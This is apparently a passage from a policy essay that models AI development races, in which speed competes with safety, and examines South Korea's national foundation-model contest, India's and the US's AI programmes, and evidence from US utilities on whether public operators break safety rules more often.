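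*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. For example, a developer might have to choose between a cautious system, with a 10 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and a powerful one, with a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of disaster. With e = 0.3, the powerful system's extra chance of winning adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to its expected value for the developer, while its extra risk subtracts 0.09 × 0.7 = 0.063, so the developer chooses the cautious system. If safety research then halves the powerful system's risk to 5 per cent, the extra risk subtracts only 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.028. The developer switches to the powerful system, and the chance of disaster rises from 1 to 5 per cent.

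With e = 0.8, the developer would have chosen the powerful system from the start, and the same research would have cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent. In this example, safety research reduces risk most when rivals are bitter, because they would have deployed the dangerous system even without it. That is surprising if one thinks of safety research as a job for calm public labs.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

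*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

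When the number of companies is above a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

An example with invented numbers helps explain this. Suppose that ten companies are racing, that a safe win is worth 50 to the winner, and that AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 100 for every company. The winner can expect 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, so no company would want to build AGI if it were alone. But a company that drops out expects −40, because somebody else will build it. A company that stays in has a one-in-ten chance of winning and expects −40 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 50 = −37, which is slightly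 better.

The example assumes that one company's departure doesn't change the danger. That is roughly true in a race among ten companies, but not in a race between two states, where one state's departure would let the other slow down without fear of losing. A government in a two-sided race therefore has more power to make the race safer than any one of ten companies, though it may also have more to fear from losing.

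*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues more generally that even an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter players from deploying, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when they decide when to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh disagree, at least for their two firms, because a high risk rules out endless racing in their model. People who expect rival governments to stop once they understand the danger are relying on Fudenberg and Koh being closer to the truth. Much depends on whether a competitor believes that its own restraint would reduce the risk, and a large state has better reason to believe this than a small company.

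In the Chicago model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer companies than the critical number, because they can invest in both speed and safety, but more dangerous when there are more. A government that pays for computing might therefore help if there are three developers but do harm if there are twelve, assuming the critical number lies between the two.

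Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could improve matters in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private competitors to slow down. But the model assumes that the project is cautious, and people dispute whether state-backed labs are. A public project ordered to catch up would instead add another fast competitor.

A company can also gain from a credible commitment to go slowly, because its rivals should then slow down as well. Armstrong's model gives an idea of how large this effect could be. If one of the two hostile states in the earlier example (e = 1, μ = 1) binds itself to total safety and the other chooses a safety level s, the second state's chance of winning is 1 − s²/2. Because the second state places no value on its rival's success, it maximises s × (1 − s²/2), which peaks at s = √(2/3), or about 0.82. It then wins two-thirds of the time, and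 the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent.

The careful state's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33, even though its chance of winning falls from a half to a third. Leaders who care mainly about who wins would refuse to accept that lower chance for the sake of safety.

The commitment also has to be believable, because once the rival slows down, the careful state could gain by cutting its own safety. Companies have rewritten voluntary policies. A government can put a commitment into law, which is harder to undo, but it can also grant itself a secret exemption that a foreign rival cannot detect.

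### The dispute over a single national or allied project

In the Chicago model, a race with fewer competitors is safer, which helps the case for combining labs into one project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares three possible developers of advanced AI: private companies, a national government, and a partnership of the United States, its allies and their companies. For safety, meaning rigorous testing before deployment, he ranks the partnership first, the national project second and the companies last. For avoiding a harmful race, he again ranks the partnership first, but puts the national project last. He seems to expect a national lab to test more carefully than a company but to provoke its rivals more. The rankings are his own judgements, and he doesn't claim that they settle the debate.

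The allied partnership owes its place mainly to its lead. The United States and its allies make most of the best AI chips and have much of the talent, so a project that pooled both would be well ahead. Belfield expects it to face less pressure and to take the time needed for safety and security. Its leaders would also have to share and discuss evidence, because allies and companies could withdraw if they disliked the project's direction. This makes a reckless decision by one person less likely.

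Under the formula s = Δ/e, a bigger lead makes the leader safer only if the lead grows by a larger factor than enmity does. Suppose a company leads a foreign rival by Δ = 0.2 and enmity is 0.3. The company can maintain a safety level of 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. If a merger doubles the lead to 0.4 but raises enmity to 1, the new project can maintain a safety level of only 0.4.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think enmity between states would grow enormously in a race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. For the sake of argument, they accept race supporters' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to protect their own survival. A state that expected such an advantage would see a rival's project as a threat to its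 existence, partly because superintelligence might disable its nuclear deterrent. It might therefore attack the project's data centres or chip factories before the work was finished, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles.

The rival might hold back from attacking in three situations. It might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be the well-informed state the argument assumes. The project might be secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or the rival might think it could still win, which requires a close race. So the clear lead that gives Belfield's project time to be careful may also give a rival a reason to attack. Belfield acknowledges this danger but argues that a partnership would frighten rivals less than a purely American project, because a leader would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret with so many allies and companies involved.

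Supporters of racing tend to describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather that both held back and races only if it expects the other to. For example, a state might value mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2 and holding back alone at 1. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 4q + (1 − q) and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above one half. A government could be that confident if it could verify what the other was doing, but a crash programme on either side would destroy that confidence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

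*The Manhattan Trap* convincingly answers people who want a race for military dominance. Its argument applies much less to a Swiss or Korean language model, which no nuclear power would regard as a threat to its survival. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one Western AGI project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end the race between Western companies, but teams inside it might still compete. It would also end a kind of competition that helps safety, since companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals. Regulation could reduce the worst of the racing without merging the companies' projects.

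Hadshar and Davidson can't tell whether a single American project would increase or reduce racing with China. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might centralise too, and bureaucracy might slow the American project down. They add that pausing would be politically harder for a project founded to beat China, even if its lead was long enough to allow it. Their best guess is that centralisation would be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, though they are very uncertain.

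Belfield's argument has a serious problem, because pausing is politically difficult. A lead gives a project the chance to be careful, but its managers still have to take that chance. Officials who have justified the project's cost by citing a foreign threat may think any pause would help the enemy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

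Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate a US national project and lightly regulated companies on four dangers. They consider the chance of losing control of AI high in both cases, with no clear difference between them. This is the danger most closely linked to hurried testing. They rate the national project lower for misuse, because it would spread dangerous models less widely, but higher for war and lasting authoritarian rule. These are again judgements, from a research institute that wants an international halt to frontier AI.

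Security is probably the best argument for a national project. Belfield ranks such a project first on protection against theft, because a state can impose strict vetting and physical security. He noted in 2024 that no company met even the third of five security levels proposed by RAND, an American research organisation. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would be harder to steal from, but add that it would be a more attractive target and might be attacked before its defences were ready.

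*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no side on whether a government should create such a project, but proposes seven safety features for one, drawing on interviews with specialists. Several address failures that inquiries found at NASA. The project would have to stop at set checkpoints until its staff had shown that continuing was safe, so nobody would have to prove, as Thiokol's engineers did, that disaster was coming. Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. A team separate from the project's managers would estimate the risk at each checkpoint.

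Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block new training runs. Staff who disagreed with a decision could file a complaint through a dissent channel, where it would have to be resolved as well as recorded, and they could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president, which cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.

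A board with binding powers could make a state's commitment to safety more believable, which is what the careful state in the earlier calculation needed. But a foreign rival would have to know about the board and trust that it was independent. The president or Congress could also remove the board's powers when the race seemed close, which is when those powers would matter most. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race for AGI, and wants a separate division to prepare for diplomacy with adversaries in case they do.

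### Prestige, employees and national loyalties

The models mostly leave out prestige. The competitors in them care about finishing first, but a government can also gain prestige by unveiling a model at a summit, even if the model is far from the world's best. This matters for the hopeless laggard in the earlier table, which waited because it stood to gain 0.016 from gambling and lose 0.02. If the launch itself were worth just 0.005 to its minister, the lab would gamble. A company may also launch a mediocre model to impress investors. Prestige could also encourage caution, since failure would be humiliating, but only if the public would hear about it.

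Each competitor in the three models also acts as a single decision-maker, while a real lab has employees who may object. Researchers who think their company is reckless can join a rival or talk to journalists. This would be much harder in a high-security government project. Belfield describes investigations of employees' finances and private lives, restrictions on foreign travel, and windowless rooms where staff can't bring their own phones. He expects these conditions to make it hard to recruit and keep people. They could also discourage the independent-minded researchers who would be most likely to complain about a skipped test.

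Companies can be rivals for national reasons too. Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A commercial lab that sees its foreign competitors this way has some of the enmity that existed only between states in the earlier examples.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that enmity is equal between all teams, but mention varying it as a possible refinement. In a balanced race, a team that takes more risk gains its extra wins equally from all its rivals, so e becomes its average enmity towards them. Suppose six companies are racing, three in each of two hostile countries. Each has an enmity of 0.3 towards its two domestic rivals and 1 towards its three foreign ones. The average is (2 × 0.3 + 3 × 1)/5 = 0.72. With μ = 1, safety is 1/(6 × 0.72) = 0.23, and the chance of disaster is 77 per cent.

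Merging the companies on each side into a national project would leave two competitors with an enmity of 1 and reduce the chance of disaster to 50 per cent. But if the six companies had felt an enmity of only 0.3 towards all their rivals, the chance of disaster would have started at 44 per cent, and the same merger would have raised it to 50 per cent. The case for national projects is therefore stronger if companies already see foreign labs as enemies, and weaker if government involvement would make them do so.

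## National AI programmes with catch-up targets and launch dates

A government that fears falling behind can support a lab on terms that reflect that fear. It can set a catch-up target, which requires the national model to reach a given share of the performance of the world's best models. It can also set a political deadline, which is based on a summit, an election or an order rather than the state of the work. South Korea's science ministry did both in its Independent AI Foundation Model project, launched in June 2025. The ministry has published detailed scores, so outsiders can see fairly well what it rewards.

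### The rules of the Korean contest

In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, from fifteen applicants. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry judged the applicants on technical ability, goals, strategy and expected impact, and gave credit for letting other companies use the finished models commercially. It offered the teams training data, help with recruiting, and processors for those that needed them. It planned to cut one team every six months until two were left. The aim was a Korean model that performed at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading models.

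In each evaluation, a team can earn up to 100 points: 40 from benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities), 35 from a panel of ten outside experts, and 25 from users. LG won the first evaluation, in January 2026, with 90.2 points. The ministry had planned to cut one team but cut two. Digital Today reports that NC AI had a low benchmark score.

Naver Cloud was cut from South Korea's national AI foundation model competition for breaking a rule that carried no points, although it had scored enough to stay. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* explains that teams had to train their models from newly initialised weights, not weights someone else had already trained. Naver had taken its model's video and sound components from an existing open model and left their weights unchanged. It later said that it had its own versions and that the borrowed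 share was small. The evaluation was over by then, according to the ministry's briefing in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026).

Motif Technologies, which has a very small research team, took one of the vacant places. The table shows scores from the second evaluation, taken from Kim (2026), *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*. The outside index is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The "agency tests" are those of Korea's National Information Society Agency.

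| Team | Outside index, raw score | Outside index (25) | Agency tests (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35.0 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37.4 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31.0 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47.4 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif led easily on the outside index but lost its place on 18 August 2026, finishing only 3.2 points behind LG. It did worst with users, and complained that people who knew which company had built each model might have favoured famous names. *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* (김, 2026) reports that the ministry and the teams have since discussed hiding the names in the third round. Each surviving team got about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors, which cost some 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent.

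The ministry's threshold for the 95 per cent target is lower than the reported scores imply. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026) cites the government for a threshold of 57, which is 95 per cent of 60. But the best foreign model, Claude Opus, scored 63 on the outside index, which would put the threshold at about 60. The other two foreign models the newspaper lists scored 62 and 61, so even the average of the three would give about 59. The ministry may have used an older score or a different set of models, but Money Today gives no basis for the figure.

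The three winners fell far short of the target by either calculation, scoring 31 to 37, or roughly half to three-fifths of the best foreign score. The target therefore didn't decide who stayed in. Teams had to beat other Korean teams, which can be more stressful than meeting a fixed standard because a team's own progress doesn't protect it if its rivals improve as much. Kim adds that the ministry revises the development goals every six months to keep up with the field.

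The first round was easier on teams in one respect, because each team chose the foreign model that its own model was compared with for ten of the 100 points. The ministry could announce that LG and others had reached 100 per cent or more of their targets. A state can also set no catch-up target, as Switzerland did with Apertus.

### What safety was worth

Safety counted for very few points in the Korean contest, and none of them came directly from the outside index. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) lists the index's nine tests, which cover areas such as office work, coding and physics. The closest to a safety test is one that measures how often a model makes up facts.

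The points came from the National Information Society Agency's benchmark. According to Digital Today, the benchmark was worth 10 points in the first round, and the agency tested reliability and safety jointly with the AI Safety Institute. It was worth 15 points in the second round. 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* that the ministry listed safety as one of seven areas. Kim lists eight areas, including both "safety" and "social safety".

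Neither report gives the points for each area. If the areas counted equally, safety was worth 15/7 = 2.1 points on the ministry's list, or 2 × 15/8 = 3.75 points on Kim's. The areas may have had different weights, since Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom but received slightly fewer points.

The totals were so close that a team that ignored safety completely might have lost over two to four points out of 100. But those points give a team little reason to do more than pass the agency's tests. Even a perfect score on the agency's whole benchmark would have raised Motif only from 65.8 to 68.1 points, still behind LG. Among users, Motif scored 4.8 points below LG. A team with two weeks left before an evaluation would probably gain more by improving the website that users try than by investigating a strange result in a safety test.

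LG's result is the best evidence that the judges valued safety. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that LG earned praise for its clear attention to safe and trustworthy AI, and Kim notes its relatively high score in the agency's safety tests. LG came first with the experts, but only by 0.2 points. The experts scored strategy and technology, achievements and plans, and wider impact, so we can't tell how many points, if any, LG's attention to safety earned. LG also had the lowest score of the four on the outside index. If it gave up some performance for safety, it still kept its place.

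The expert judges praised SK Telecom for supplying its model for use in defence. A team that wants to please them might therefore look for military customers, and errors in a hastily tested model can do more harm in military work.

### The American restriction and Korea's bigger project

In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, according to Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026). The restriction was brief, but it strengthened the case for national models because governments saw that the US could cut off a service their banks and hospitals might come to depend on.

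Such an order can make a national model more valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign model is worth 100 to a country and its own model would be worth 60. The country gains nothing from having its own model while access to the foreign one is certain. If there is a 20 per cent chance of losing access, the national model is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12 as insurance, so V in the rule for skipping a safety step rises from 0 to 12. Δp may rise too, since insurance is useless if it arrives after the loss. But an unreliable model is also poor insurance, so a government that wants the model as insurance should also want it tested.

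After the United States restricted the American models on national security grounds, South Korea responded by hurrying to build a model with similar uses. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that in July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised a national cybersecurity model by the end of the year. Developers would make it by training existing Korean models on security data. Bae warned that AI can find weaknesses in software and exploit them "with ease". That is equally true of the model he promised, so a political deadline applies to a model that could do real damage in the wrong hands.

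The June order can't fully explain Korea's hurry, because the ministry had set the 95 per cent target a year earlier. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge of the project, traces the government's change of mind to April 2026, when Anthropic presented a preview of its model Claude Mythos. In NewsTomato's *독파모·프론티어 AI 양방향 추진…"범용성·글로벌 경쟁력 확보 병행* (2026), he says that Washington then halted the model's release and that Korea had to work very hard over its participation in Project Glasswing, an American project connected with the model. The preview also showed how far ahead the American companies were. Fear of losing access and fear of falling behind both pushed the ministry to hurry, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

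On 2 October 2026 Ryu announced a second, much bigger programme to build a frontier model. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), of which 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors and the rest for training data. Companies would have to match the sum. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the companies in the existing contest had told the ministry they couldn't compete at the frontier without something on this scale.

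The new programme has a more modest target. At the press briefing announcing it, Ryu said that matching the richest American companies was unrealistic and that he hoped instead to come close to China's best open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

It is hard to tell whether this will raise or lower the pressure on the labs. Ryu admitted that the old contest had left eliminated companies with a stigma, and a project that pools resources would have fewer losers. But the government would now also be an investor. It chose to buy shares so that the public could benefit from the returns, which gives it an interest in sales that it didn't have when it lent out processors. A disappointing model will also be harder for a minister to explain after spending 4.7 trillion won on one project than after spreading a smaller sum over several teams.

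The old contest continues with a narrower focus on industry, but critics doubt that it still makes sense. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model once it exists (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to state its goal and deadline, because next year's frontier will be different from today's. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, was harsher. He pointed out that American and Chinese models were already improving when the ministry designed the contest, and said that "what was lacking was our strategy" (quoted in Nam).

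Korea's dates aren't very rigid. The final choice of two teams has slipped from the end of 2026 to February 2027. When Motif joined the second round late, the ministry was ready to adjust the evaluation by about a month so that it would have as much time as the other teams. The frontier programme can't invite bids until parliament has voted on the budget in December, and is due to start in March 2027. The ministry had not settled the selection criteria when Ryu announced the programme, so there was still time to include safety conditions.

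### A summit in Delhi and 270 days in Washington

India's political deadline was the India AI Impact Summit, which the government was to host in February 2026. The government wanted to show there what the country could do, especially with national models. In November 2025 Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the subsidised company Sarvam, told Das, in *Sarvam likely to unveil India's maiden sovereign AI model by February*, that "we are trying to get the model out by February". Das expected the launch before or during the summit.

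Although "trying" is a softer commitment than an order, Sarvam had promised an open model with 120 billion parameters and had about three months left. Asked whether India's new data protection rules would force developers to change their models, Raghavan said he saw no problem, because language models don't store data as apps do. He may be right, and he acknowledged that the rules are open to interpretation. But retraining a model can be expensive, so a company with a summit approaching has a strong reason to prefer an interpretation that doesn't require changes.

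After the June restriction, Indian developers and policy analysts called for more independence from American AI, but not all of them wanted to race. Manabendra Saharia, who builds models of India's geography at IIT Delhi, says in Shaastra that a country doesn't have to choose between competing at the frontier and giving up on building its own models. BharatGen, a government-funded initiative led from IIT Bombay, has joined a project in which seven countries build a shared model that each can adapt. Joining such a project lets a country insure itself against further restrictions without having to outcompete other developers.

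The US Genesis Mission has the most precise dates of the three. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build a platform that joins federal data, supercomputers and AI models for scientific research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 120 days to plan how to bring in the data, and 240 days to review robotic laboratories that AI could direct. It had to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" on at least one challenge within 270 days, or by about 21 August 2026, according to Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025).

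It is unclear whether the department met that last date. In June its nuclear weapons agency presented Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle that it had designed with AI on a "sharply compressed timeline", and called it the first tangible demonstration of the platform (NNSA, 2026). In late July the department showed a recorded demonstration at a summit in Washington (Bordoloi, 2026, *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Platform Demo at Technology Summit*). The department's newsletter from the end of August highlights 278 research projects and announces a planned open model, Genesis-Science-1, but doesn't mention an initial operating capability.

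The department could argue that either demonstration was enough, because the order required only a first capability on a single challenge. Such a loose requirement may create little pressure to drop a test. It may also encourage officials to have something to show on the day, whether or not the whole system is ready.

According to Nuclear News's summary of the order, the platform must follow rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, which help protect it from theft and intrusion. The summary mentions no review of whether the AI models and agents behave safely, although the order calls for agents that automate research. Political appointees set the mission's priorities and run it. Some of the models come from companies that test them before release, but a company's tests of a chatbot may reveal little about how an agent that directs laboratory equipment behaves.

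The mission's own targets are also easier to state for speed than for safety. One of its 26 challenges is "Delivering Nuclear Energy that is Faster, Safer, Cheaper". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says this challenge aims to halve the time reactor projects take and cut operating costs by more than 50 per cent, but it gives no figure for "safer". The institute wants the department to choose fewer challenges and show Congress measurable results before asking for more money. That is sensible advice for a programme with so many challenges, but it would make the choice of measurements very important.

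### Whether anyone actually cut safety work

The rewards and dates in these programmes are documented, but the claim that they led any team to cut safety work is an inference, without direct testimony to support it.

The closest evidence of pressure to cut safety corners comes from Korea. Soon after the ministry chose the first five teams, The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Be the National AI Champion," but Challengers Fear Elimination* described them as under considerable pressure. People in the project worried that a company eliminated in the last round would lose everything it had invested, and some teams were already planning for what they would do if eliminated. None of them mentioned dropping a safety test, but they were speaking before the first evaluation and had yet to face the hardest choices.

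The same article offers slight evidence that caution may have hurt one applicant's chances. Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app, applied unsuccessfully. Industry sources said that training a model on people's messages would have raised serious privacy risks and that Kakao had been cautious from the start. But they also blamed its decision to apply without a broad group of partners, and the ministry never said that caution counted against Kakao.

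The absence of complaints from the teams about safety work is weak evidence that there are no problems. NASA's workers described the schedule pressure on them when investigators asked, but nobody has questioned the Korean, Indian or American teams in that way. A company that hopes to win the next round of state support also has little reason to volunteer such information. The teams did have chances to object to the criteria for the second round, which the ministry settled after many consultations with them. The ministry says that none objected to the final version.

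Defenders of these programmes can fairly argue that a hurried team does less harm if its model is weak. The three Korean winners scored at most three-fifths as high as the best foreign model. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, skipping the test for that danger adds almost nothing to the risk, and models of AI races suggest that only fairly capable laggards gamble dangerously. This argument works well for today's Korean models, taken as general chatbots. But the danger depends on a model's abilities rather than its rank, so a model well behind the frontier in 2026 may still have abilities that careful developers would have tested for when the frontier was lower. Motif's model, for example, scored 74.9 on a test of solving programming tasks from the command line, far ahead of the other Korean teams, and skills of that kind are also useful to hackers.

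The reply also becomes weaker as the programmes succeed. The new Korean programme aims to produce much stronger models, and the ministry encourages teams to release their work openly. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall the weights. If Korean teams learn while their models are weak that safety is worth two to four points, they may keep treating it that way once the models are strong enough for safety to matter.

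Public scoring could also help safety, because a ministry can reward it in a way that a company's customers rarely do, for example by giving it 15 or 20 points. The ministry would then have to guard against teams that prepare only for the test. AfterQuery, an American data company, reportedly approached the Korean teams in July 2026 with data and methods that could raise their scores on particular benchmarks (서, 2026, *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*). Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation, but people in the industry objected that it sees only a model's answers and not its training. A team could prepare for a published safety test in the same way, by training its model to refuse the test's questions without making it much safer.

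The proposals for the third round mostly concern problems other than safety. The teams want benchmarks to count for less. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) reports that academics and industry figures want more varied tests, clearer measures of usefulness and better support for losing teams. One of them says that a national model should suit Korea's security needs, but none asks for more points for safety.

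The rule that removed Naver Cloud may be a better example to follow than a higher score for safety. Teams had to meet it however many points they earned, and the experts enforced it by reading technical reports and training logs instead of relying on the model's answers. With the same access, they could check which safety tests a team had planned, which it had run and what it did about the results.

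## Whether public operators break safety rules more often than private ones

South Korea's science ministry enforced its rule on borrowed weights against a private company. Regulators may find it harder to punish a public body, and public managers may break rules more often as a result. Nobody can test this on AI labs yet, because few are state-backed and few binding rules apply to any lab. But in the United States, governments and companies both run power plants, hospitals and water utilities, and regulators keep records of their violations.

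### Why a public manager might take the risk

Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* assumes that a manager obeys a rule when obeying it is less burdensome than breaking it. New pollution filters cost public and private plants the same. A company can usually pass that cost on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or find the money elsewhere. Obeying the rule therefore takes more political effort for the public manager.

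Public managers may also face milder consequences than private ones for breaking a rule. A company that breaks the law can lose customers and share value on top of any fine. A public agency rarely closes, and it may have allies who can get it exempted. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost a series of court cases over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress.

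Regulators have reasons to be lenient with public agencies. Taxpayers, whom the regulator is supposed to protect, end up paying an agency's fines, and the regulator may depend on the agency's services. As Konisky and Teodoro note, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro tested this theory with EPA records. For the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 346 of the plants and 186 of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Private investors owned only 480 of these.

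To compare similar operators, they controlled for the state, the year, and local incomes, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up. For plants and hospitals, they also controlled for the type of facility, whether it was a major source of pollution, and its record of inspections and violations. For water utilities, they controlled for the source of the water, the number of people served, the age of the system and past violations. The table shows the differences that remained. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

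| Outcome | Public operators compared with similar private ones | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Air: out of compliance during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Air: high-priority violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water: monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Air: violator receives a sanction | 1% less likely | No |
| Air: violator receives a fine | 20% less likely | Yes |
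| Water: violator faces formal enforcement | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences in violations are consistent but small in absolute terms. In a typical year, about 5 per cent of the plants and hospitals had a high-priority violation, so "20 per cent more likely" means a difference of about one percentage point. A public water utility could expect one more health violation than a private one every 50 years, and one more monitoring violation every five or six.

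Of the violations in these records, monitoring violations are the most like cutting a safety corner. They usually mean that staff took too few water samples, analysed them badly or reported the results late. Konisky and Teodoro consider them a better measure of management than health violations, because a polluted river can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility.

The results are less firm outside these three groups. When Konisky and Teodoro included every facility that must report to the EPA under the Clean Air Act, public ones still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The evidence of lenient enforcement is also weaker, because only the difference in fines is significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the other differences still count because their data cover nearly every case. Their argument holds for describing what happened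 in those years, but chance could easily have produced differences that small.

Konisky doesn't think the results justify selling public utilities. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, he warned that privatisation can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure.

### The disagreement over water

An earlier study, *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (Wallsten and Kosec, 2008), used data on every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003 and found that ownership generally made no difference to compliance. Having other water systems in the same county did seem to help, which gives residents and officials something to compare their own with. In a working paper, Kosec and Wallsten had concluded that ownership may "simply not matter much".

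Konisky and Teodoro reply in a footnote that Wallsten and Kosec's own analysis shows several differences between public and private systems, and that the two sets of results broadly agree after allowing for differences in method. System size could partly explain the different results. Wallsten and Kosec included every small-town system, while Konisky and Teodoro excluded those serving fewer than 10,000 people. In the working paper, the results reversed for systems serving more than 100,000 people, so an average over all sizes could hide real differences in both directions.

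Fu, Liu and Swallow's later study, *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, found a different pattern for monitoring. Public systems committed more health violations than private ones but fewer monitoring and reporting violations, and differences between municipalities explained much of the variation. There is therefore stronger evidence that public utilities pollute more than that they skip more tests, though skipping tests is the closer parallel to what a rushed AI lab might do.

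The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found mistakes in the EPA's data on who owns each water system and noted that the EPA doesn't correct them. Random mistakes would make public and private systems look more alike than they are.

Following the same system through a sale is a better way to isolate the effect of ownership. Sorensen Montoya, an economist at the University of Colorado, did this for systems that towns had sold to companies. After a sale, a system had 1.4 fewer violations, and an index of regulated contaminants fell by 20 per cent. But towns may sell when a system needs repairs they can't afford, so part of the improvement may come from the buyer's money. A state-backed AI lab that struggles to get computing time might have a similar shortage of resources, but one with a generous budget would not.

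Elections also seem to affect how well public utilities perform. Bodéré, Brancaccio and Kang found in *Inefficiencies in Local Infrastructure* that water pollution was higher among California's municipal utilities where local politicians faced weaker electoral competition. Politicians who might lose office over water pollution have a reason to pay to prevent it, but voters are much less likely to notice if a national AI lab drops a safety test.

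### Reactors under market pressure

Water utilities have few direct competitors, so their records are weak evidence of whether competition makes operators careless. American nuclear reactors provide a better test. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners had to accept the market price. Some policymakers feared that these owners would neglect safety to protect their profits.

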